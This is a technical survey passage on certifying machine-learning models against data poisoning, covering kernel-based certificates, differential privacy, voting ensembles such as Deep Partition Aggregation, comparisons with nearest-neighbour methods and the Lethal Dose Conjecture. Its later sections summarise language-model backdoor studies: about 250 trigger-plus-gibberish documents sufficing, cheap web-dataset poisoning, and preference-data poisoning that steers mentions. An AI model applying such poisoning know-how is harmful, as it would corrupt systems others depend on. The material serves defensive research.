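Networks become simpler to analyze as their layers get wider. In the limit of infinite width, training gives the same predictions as a method that compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity, the neural tangent kernel. The kernel is large for two inputs if a training step on one would strongly change the network's output for the other. It depends on the inputs and the network's design but not on the labels, so flipping labels can't change it.

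Sabanayagam and colleagues derived exact certificates against label flipping by using the fact that an infinitely wide network, trained with a suitable measure of error, is equivalent to a support vector machine. Each training example votes for its own label, with a weight proportional to its similarity to the input and to an importance between 0 and some limit C. Training determines this importance, so flipping one label can still change how much every other example counts. The exact calculation is practical only for a few hundred labeled examples.

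Many graph datasets are small enough for this. A graph network's prediction for a node also uses the node's neighbors. On the Karate Club network, a record of friendships in a sports club, flipping one label could reduce a standard graph network's accuracy by 50%. Removing the network's nonlinear activation made it much more robust. Sabanayagam and colleagues also found that, across the datasets they tried, the worst-case accuracy of most designs stayed level over a range of medium-sized attacks before falling further.

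Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, had earlier used the same kernel to certify wide graph networks against altered node features, including backdoors. Those certificates are sound but not exact, because altered features change the kernel too. (In their 2026 paper on graph networks, Gosch and colleagues use voting among separately trained networks instead of the tangent kernel.)

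Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found a case that takes little computation even for large datasets. A support vector machine gives an example less than the full importance C only if the other examples already support its label strongly enough. If C is very small, no example can get that much support. Every example then has importance C, whatever the labels are, and the prediction is simply the sign of

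y_1 Q_1 + y_2 Q_2 + … + y_N Q_N,

where y_i is the label of training example i, written as 1 or −1, and Q_i is its similarity to the input. Flipping a label now affects only that example's own term.

This is a weighted nearest-neighbor vote in which every training example takes part. Suppose five examples labeled A have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to the input, and two labeled B have similarities of 0.3 and 0.2. A leads by 2.7. The best attack first flips the label of the most similar A, which reduces the lead by 1.8 to 0.9. Flipping the next one reduces it by 1.6, and B wins. The prediction is therefore certified against one flip, the same as for an ordinary vote of 5 to 2. With several classes, the calculation is still exact and fast.

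On CIFAR-10, this certified some predictions against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set. That is a strong guarantee for a single model, but it depends on removing most of what makes a network hard to certify. The features came from a separate encoder trained without labels. The network on top had one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, so it was a linear classifier on those features. The small C also limits how closely the network can fit its training data, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy stayed competitive.

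The attacker can't insert or alter images, either. An inserted image could have features that give it a Q large enough to outweigh thousands of others, while in kNN it would have only one vote.

For networks of finite width, the certificate is only approximate. If w is the width of the narrowest layer, the network's output differs from that of the support vector machine by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Widening that layer from 1,000 to 1,000,000 neurons reduces ln(w)/√w only from 0.22 to 0.014. If the infinite network's output is near the decision boundary, the real network could therefore predict a different class, and the certificate wouldn't apply to it.

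### Training with privacy noise

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, which also protects against poisoning. Private training clips each example's gradient and adds random noise at each step, so one example can barely affect the result. In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Practical versions allow a small probability δ that this guarantee fails.

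Each further replacement multiplies the bound by e^ε again. Suppose private training on some dataset produces a network that labels x "cat" with probability 90% and "dog" with probability 10%, depending on the noise in training. For "dog" to become the more likely label, its probability must grow by a factor of five. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, sixteen replacements can raise it by a factor of at most e^1.6, or about 4.95, so "cat" remains more likely. With ε = 1, the guarantee covers only one replacement.

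This certifies the most likely label over many possible training runs. Finding that label and estimating its probability requires training many networks with fresh noise, as in the noise-based certificates. The guarantee for a single network is weaker because it only bounds the probability of an error. If a clean run would mislabel x with a probability of 1%, then after sixteen replacements the probability is at most about 5%, and the network in use may still be one that mislabels x.

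According to Rose and Oprea, Ma and colleagues first used differential privacy to certify average accuracy in 2019, and Liu and colleagues extended this to single inputs in 2023. The method works for networks of any design because the noise limits the effect of each example, without anyone having to track the weights through training. But the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned examples. A small ε also requires a lot of noise, which makes the network less accurate.

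### Missing guarantees and actual attacks

None of this proves that networks are easier to poison than kNN. A certificate may be missing only because the bounds are loose or the solver ran out of time. In the half-moons test with 10 weights, the total width of the intervals was 22 times that of the range a label flip could produce. Failing to certify a prediction with those intervals would be very weak evidence that one flip could change it.

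Actual attacks on networks often succeed, though. Besides the Karate Club result, Sabanayagam and colleagues cite an attack that flipped one label in a small version of a citation dataset and reduced a graph network's accuracy by over 17%. Some of the attacks in the *SAGE* comparison also succeeded almost every time against undefended networks.

The October 2025 study by Souly, Rando and colleagues tested poisoning of language models at a much larger scale. They added documents in which a trigger phrase comes before gibberish, to make the trained model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size tested. Larger training sets didn't dilute the poison, probably because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger.

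Getting 250 documents into a training set may not be difficult. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite a finding that $60 would have been enough to poison several widely used datasets collected from the web.

kNN can also be poisoned with a number of examples that doesn't grow with the training set. With k = 500, an attacker who inserts 251 copies of a triggered input with the wrong label always controls the prediction for that input, whether the training set has ten thousand examples or ten billion. But a kNN user can work out this number in advance and raise k if it is too low. The language-model experiments give only an upper limit on how much poison a model can withstand, because a better attack might need fewer than 250 documents. They also didn't include a nearest-neighbor classifier, so they don't show which kind of model is easier to poison.

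## Voting over many networks, and how it compares with nearest neighbors

Vote counting requires a group of networks, because a single network has no separate votes. If each network trains on its own share of the data and the group takes a majority vote, a poisoned example can affect only the networks that trained on it. The vote margin gives a certificate against arbitrary replacements, insertions and removals. The networks can have any design, because the proof assumes that a network trained on even one poisoned example could output any label.

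### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi call their version Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). It has three steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of P parts. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by P.
2. Train one network on each part.
3. To label an input, run all P networks and return the most common label, with a fixed ranking of labels for ties.

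An example's part depends only on its own contents, so inserting or removing an example changes at most one vote and lowers the margin by at most two. With s_a votes for the winning label a and s_b for the runner-up b, the label therefore stays the same for up to

⌊(s_a − s_b − t) / 2⌋

insertions and removals, where t is 1 if b wins ties against a and 0 otherwise, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than P/2.

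The proof requires an untouched part to produce exactly the same network before and after the attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each part before training and fix the random seed. They also compute image normalization constants separately for each part, since shared constants would let one poisoned image influence every network. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, the guarantee protects triggered inputs only if the trigger does not fool an ensemble trained on clean data, which is the same condition as for nearest neighbors.

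Each network gets very little data. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions and removals at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
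| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

A network trained on only 20 images of digits is wrong half the time, but the vote is still right for 93% of the test images, presumably because the wrong votes are spread over several digits. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are harder to classify. Splitting that training set into 250 parts instead of 50 raises the largest possible certificate from 25 changes to 125, but it makes the networks so much less accurate that the typical certificate shrinks.

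### Bagging

Bagging trains each network on a random subsample instead of a fixed part. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) draw m examples from a training set of n, allowing repeats, and train a network on them. The classifier predicts the label that a network trained this way is most likely to give. They estimate each label's probability from the votes of 1,000 networks.

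Suppose an attacker replaces r examples. A subsample avoids all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^m, and poisoning then has no effect on its network. In the worst case, all the other networks switch from a to b. If p_a and p_b are the probabilities of the two labels, a stays ahead as long as

p_a − p_b > 2 · (1 − (1 − r/n)^m).

For example, if n = 60,000, m = 30, p_a = 0.65 and p_b = 0.15, the certificate is 572 replacements. With that many replacements, a quarter of the subsamples contain at least one replaced example. Separate formulas give 816 for an attacker who only inserts examples and 1,370 for one who only removes them. Removals do less damage because the examples that remain are all clean. Jia, Cao and Gong prove that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about how the networks learn.

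The guarantee is probabilistic because 1,000 networks give only estimates of p_a and p_b. In the experiments, every certificate for a test set is correct with 99.9% confidence for the whole set. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) object in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that an online service may label an unlimited number of inputs, so the chance of at least one wrong certificate keeps growing. Chen and colleagues replace the random draws with a hash, which limits how many subsamples any one example can enter.

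### What one poisoned example costs

In a partition ensemble, replacing one training example can corrupt two networks, because the old and new examples may belong to different parts. The margin can then fall by four, compared with two in kNN. The table gives the certificates for a margin of 100 when the winning label loses ties.

| The attacker can only | kNN | rNN | Partition ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
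| Replace examples | 49 | 49 | 24 |
| Insert examples | 49 | 99 | 49 |
| Remove examples | 49 | 99 | 49 |
| Flip labels | 49 | 49 | 49, if the hash ignores labels |

The ensemble is at a disadvantage to kNN only when the attacker can change the contents that determine which part an example is assigned to. When the hash is the sum of an image's pixels, flipping the label leaves the image in the same part, so it affects only one network.

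rNN does better against insertions because a stored example can't switch sides. One can think of rNN as a partition ensemble with a single example in each part, where each example votes for its own label if it lies within r of the input and otherwise abstains. Removing an example only silences a voter, whereas a corrupted network can take a vote from a and give it to b.

The same margin is harder to reach when there are fewer votes, though. A lead of 100 is 2% of the votes in kNN with k = 5,000, but 40% in an ensemble of 250 networks.

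In bagging, a replaced example affects only the subsamples that include it, about one in 3,000 when m = 20 and n = 60,000. In a partition ensemble with 2,500 parts, a replacement can affect two networks, or one in 1,250. Which ensemble has the higher certified accuracy can therefore depend on the kind of change. On MNIST with m = 100, bagging had a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 changes of any kind. DPA with 1,200 parts had 92.1% against 100 insertions or removals, but 86.5% against 200, the number needed to cover 100 replacements.

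### Overlapping parts

Finite Aggregation, by Wang and colleagues, lets the networks' training sets overlap. It splits the data into P · d small buckets, sends each bucket to d networks, and trains P · d networks. Each network still trains on about 1/P of the data, so its accuracy stays about the same. A poisoned example now reaches d networks, but some of them may already vote against the winning label, and the attacker gains less from corrupting those.

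Suppose 16 networks form a ring and each bucket goes to two neighboring networks. Every second network votes for A, giving it eight votes, while B, C, D and E get two each, so A leads each rival by six. One insertion reaches one network that votes for A and one that doesn't, so switching both to B lowers A's lead over B by at most three. After two insertions A at least ties, and it keeps the prediction if it wins ties. In a plain partition ensemble of eight networks with the same vote shares, A gets four votes and each rival gets one. A's lead is three and each insertion can lower it by two, so A is safe against only one insertion.

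The practical gains are modest. On CIFAR-10 with P = 50, setting d = 32 raised certified accuracy at 10 insertions or removals from 46.4% to 50.3%, but required training 1,600 networks instead of 50. The finer count enlarged the certificate for 38% of the test images, by 1.2 changes on average.

### A second round of voting

When a network votes for a label outside the top two, a majority vote ignores which of the top two that network scored higher. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses this information. Each network first votes for the label it scored highest. The two labels with the most votes go into a second round, in which every network votes for whichever of the two it scored higher.

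Suppose seven networks vote 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog", 1 for "fox" and 1 for "horse", and every network that didn't choose "cat" ranks it second. In a simple vote, one poisoned example can change one network's vote from "cat" to "dog", so that "dog" wins 3–2. In a run-off between the two, "cat" beats "dog" 5–2 before the attack and still wins 4–3 after it.

The certificate has to cover more kinds of attack than before. An attacker can also push "cat" out in the first round by getting two other labels ahead of it, or help "fox" overtake "dog" if "fox" would be a stronger opponent in the second round. Rezaei and colleagues bound the number of poisoned examples each attack needs and take the smallest bound. In this example, corrupting one network isn't enough for any of these attacks.

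A run-off requires no extra training. Adding it to DPA raised certified accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points on MNIST and 3.1 on CIFAR-10. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, training took about 3 hours on one graphics card, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

Rezaei and colleagues also tried training several networks on each part and averaging their scores before the vote. With 50 parts and 32 networks per part, this and the run-off together certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against 20 insertions or removals, while Finite Aggregation with equally many networks certified 19.9%. Most of that gain must come from the averaging, because adding the run-off to it raised the certified share by at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10. The gain is surprisingly large, since 16 networks per part certified only 27.5% of the images, and doubling from 16 to 32 made almost no difference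 on a dataset of traffic signs. The two CIFAR-10 runs may have differed in more than the number of networks.

### Results from 2026

All these certificates assume that a single poisoned example is enough to control a network. For label flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace this assumption with an exact count of the flips each network can withstand. Suppose ten networks vote 8–2 for a label that loses ties. The ordinary certificate is 2, because changing three votes would produce a tie. If changing each of the eight votes takes 20 flips, the attacker needs 60 flips to change three, so the certificate is 59. In general, the attacker looks for the set of networks that can be corrupted with the fewest flips to change the result, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues' algorithm finds that number of flips quickly.

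On CIFAR-10, ten very wide networks withstood 219 label flips for the median correctly labeled image, while 1,000 networks of the same kind withstood 173. On MNIST, 12 networks withstood 356 flips and 1,200 withstood only 82. One network trained on all the data did better than an ensemble of such networks. Splitting the data can therefore lose robustness that the individual networks already have.

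These comparisons keep the type of network fixed, and an earlier method achieved a higher count than 219. In 2020, Levine and Feizi's version of DPA for label flips withstood 392 flips at 50% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 ordinary linear classifiers on features from the same encoder. The new counts are also exact only for infinitely wide networks.

Splitting is especially damaging for graph data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* reports that on the Cora-ML citation network, dividing the links among more than about 30 parts made the ensemble less accurate than a neural network that ignores links. The paper's method restored accuracy to between 70% and 80%. When the attacker could change both labels and links, only about ten parts were practical, and almost no certified accuracy remained against even one change.

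*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies partitioning to language models, which vote on each token. The test attack altered 10% of the human-preference training data to make the model mention a chosen subject. When the subject was "Starbucks", the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single one-billion-parameter model and 1.6% of the time against an ensemble of 20. Partition certificates can't explain this result, because the poison probably reached all 20 parts. The result suggests that voting can help well beyond what anyone can prove, at least against an attack that wasn't designed to beat it.

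### The head-to-head test

Jia and colleagues compared kNN and rNN with two ensembles, bagging and DPA, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At 1,000 poisoned MNIST examples, rNN's certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than DPA's. They attribute this to the fact that a poisoned example corrupts only one vote in kNN and rNN, and that rNN allows joint certification of many test inputs.

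For a fair comparison, the settings were chosen to give all the methods similar accuracy without an attack. On MNIST, DPA used 2,500 parts of 24 images each, and bagging used subsamples of 20 images. On CIFAR-10, DPA used 500 parts of 100 images each, and bagging used subsamples of 300.

With those settings, DPA couldn't have scored above zero at 1,000 replacements, because even a unanimous vote of 2,500 networks is certified against at most 1,250 insertions and removals, or 625 replacements. The 40.8% must therefore be rNN's own certified accuracy, which means bagging's is 17.9%. To certify any prediction against 1,000 replacements, DPA would need at least 4,000 parts, with no more than 15 images in each.

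Joint certification accounts for 15.1 points of rNN's score. Without it, rNN would have certified 25.7%, only 7.8 points more than bagging. Bagging's score doesn't include joint certification, although Chen and colleagues later showed how to certify its predictions jointly.

The CIFAR-10 settings similarly limit how much poisoning the ensembles can certify against. DPA with 500 parts can certify against at most 125 replacements, and bagging with 1,000 networks and subsamples of 300 can certify against only about 110, even if all its networks agree. The limit for kNN with k = 5,000 is about 2,500, so it is the only one of the three that can certify any predictions against more than 125 replacements.

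Matching the accuracies also meant comparing the methods at an accuracy where kNN is strong. Judging by Levine and Feizi's results, an ensemble with 500 parts labels about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and few people would use such a classifier. With 50 parts the ensemble reaches 70%, and kNN on edge histograms may not reach that accuracy with any k. A user who needs 70% would have to choose the ensemble, despite its much smaller certificates, or find better features for kNN.

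### How much of the lead comes from the features

The nearest-neighbor methods also benefited from using edge histograms, which need no training. A network trained on 100 photographs has to learn useful features from them.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* replaces the networks in DPA with small rNN classifiers that use edge histograms and abstain when they find no training example within r. On CIFAR-10, this version of DPA was about as robust as kNN and rNN. DPA's lead on photographs therefore seems to come mostly from using a method that learns well from few examples, and much less from how the votes are counted.

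Pre-trained features also help ensembles. In the bagging experiments, features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, considerably raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lai and colleagues compared a partition ensemble with kNN, using the same encoder for both and ten labeled examples per class. The ensemble had higher certified accuracy on all five datasets at three poisoned examples. Jia and colleagues found the opposite order, though Lai and colleagues' tests used very little data.

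Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a full-sized training set, but Levine and Feizi's label-flip experiments give some idea of what to expect. Their 1,000 linear classifiers reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the encoder had learned from the training images, so the guarantee couldn't cover altered images. With an equally good encoder from a clean outside source, the guarantee against 392 label flips would become one against 392 insertions and removals, or 196 replacements. At 500 replacements, where CLIP features raised kNN's certified accuracy by 43.0%, an ensemble of 1,000 classifiers couldn't certify any predictions. An ensemble would need at least 2,000 classifiers, each trained on 25 images or fewer, which might be feasible with features that good.

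### What each method costs

Levine and Feizi's MNIST ensemble has 1,200 networks. Each took about 20 seconds to train, so training them all on one graphics card takes between six and seven hours. The runs are independent, so several machines can share them. Prediction may eventually take more computation than training, because every prediction requires running all 1,200 networks.

kNN has no training step, but it has to search the stored examples for every prediction. Storage is less of a problem than it sounds. With 500 features per image at four bytes each, 60,000 examples take up 120 megabytes, while 2,500 networks with a million weights each take up 10 gigabytes. Keeping the examples may be unacceptable for other reasons, for instance if they are medical records. An ensemble can discard its training data once the networks are ready.

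A larger certificate also weakens the two methods in different ways. To withstand e replacements, kNN needs a k of at least 2e, so the vote includes less similar examples. A partition ensemble needs at least 4e parts, so each network learns from less data. kNN loses less accuracy when distances in the feature space reflect the labels well over a wide neighborhood. Networks can learn their own features, which helps when no good distance measure exists, but each one needs enough examples to do so.

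### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

All these methods certify far fewer changes on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, such differences come from how many clean examples each task requires.

The precise version concerns an input x whose most likely label is y. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner labels x as y with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that an attacker who knows the clean data distribution can reduce any learner trained on N examples to guessing on x by inserting and removing, on average, at most a constant times N/n examples. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their data, such as one that always answers "cat".

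If one training example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs n examples can't rely on getting a clean sample.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* analyzes three special cases. In the easiest, the features already separate the inputs into one group per class, and the learner only has to match labels to groups. With c classes, this takes on the order of c examples, and an attacker has to change about N/c. Levine and Feizi tested a method on a task close to this case, telling ones from sevens in MNIST images. A special version of their label-flip method was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction could withstand 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. In the hardest case, the training data consists of M unrelated inputs, so only copies of x reveal its label, and the attacker needs to change only those copies,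 about N/M in total. In the third case, the classes form round, overlapping clouds of points.

The general conjecture remains unproved, and it seems too strong for noisy labels. Suppose identical inputs have the label A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time. A majority vote needs about n = 4,100 examples to pick A with 90% probability. With N = 1 million examples, A leads by about 20,000 votes, so an attacker has to insert about 20,000 B's, while N/n is 244. If the split is 50.1% to 49.9%, n rises to about 410,000. With N = 100 million, N/n is still 244, but the attacker needs about 200,000 insertions. The ratio of insertions to N/n grows without limit as the labels get noisier, so no single constant can work. The argument for overlapping clouds doesn't settle this, because it shows how many clean examples are necessary without showing that they are enough.

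The opposite direction doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a learner reliably labels x from n examples, a partition ensemble with N/n parts tolerates a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n. Learners that need less data therefore give larger certificates. On CIFAR-10, stronger data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, let the networks reach the same accuracy with half the data. The ensemble could then have twice as many parts, and it withstood about twice as many poisoned examples at a similar certified accuracy. On traffic signs, it withstood more than three times as many.
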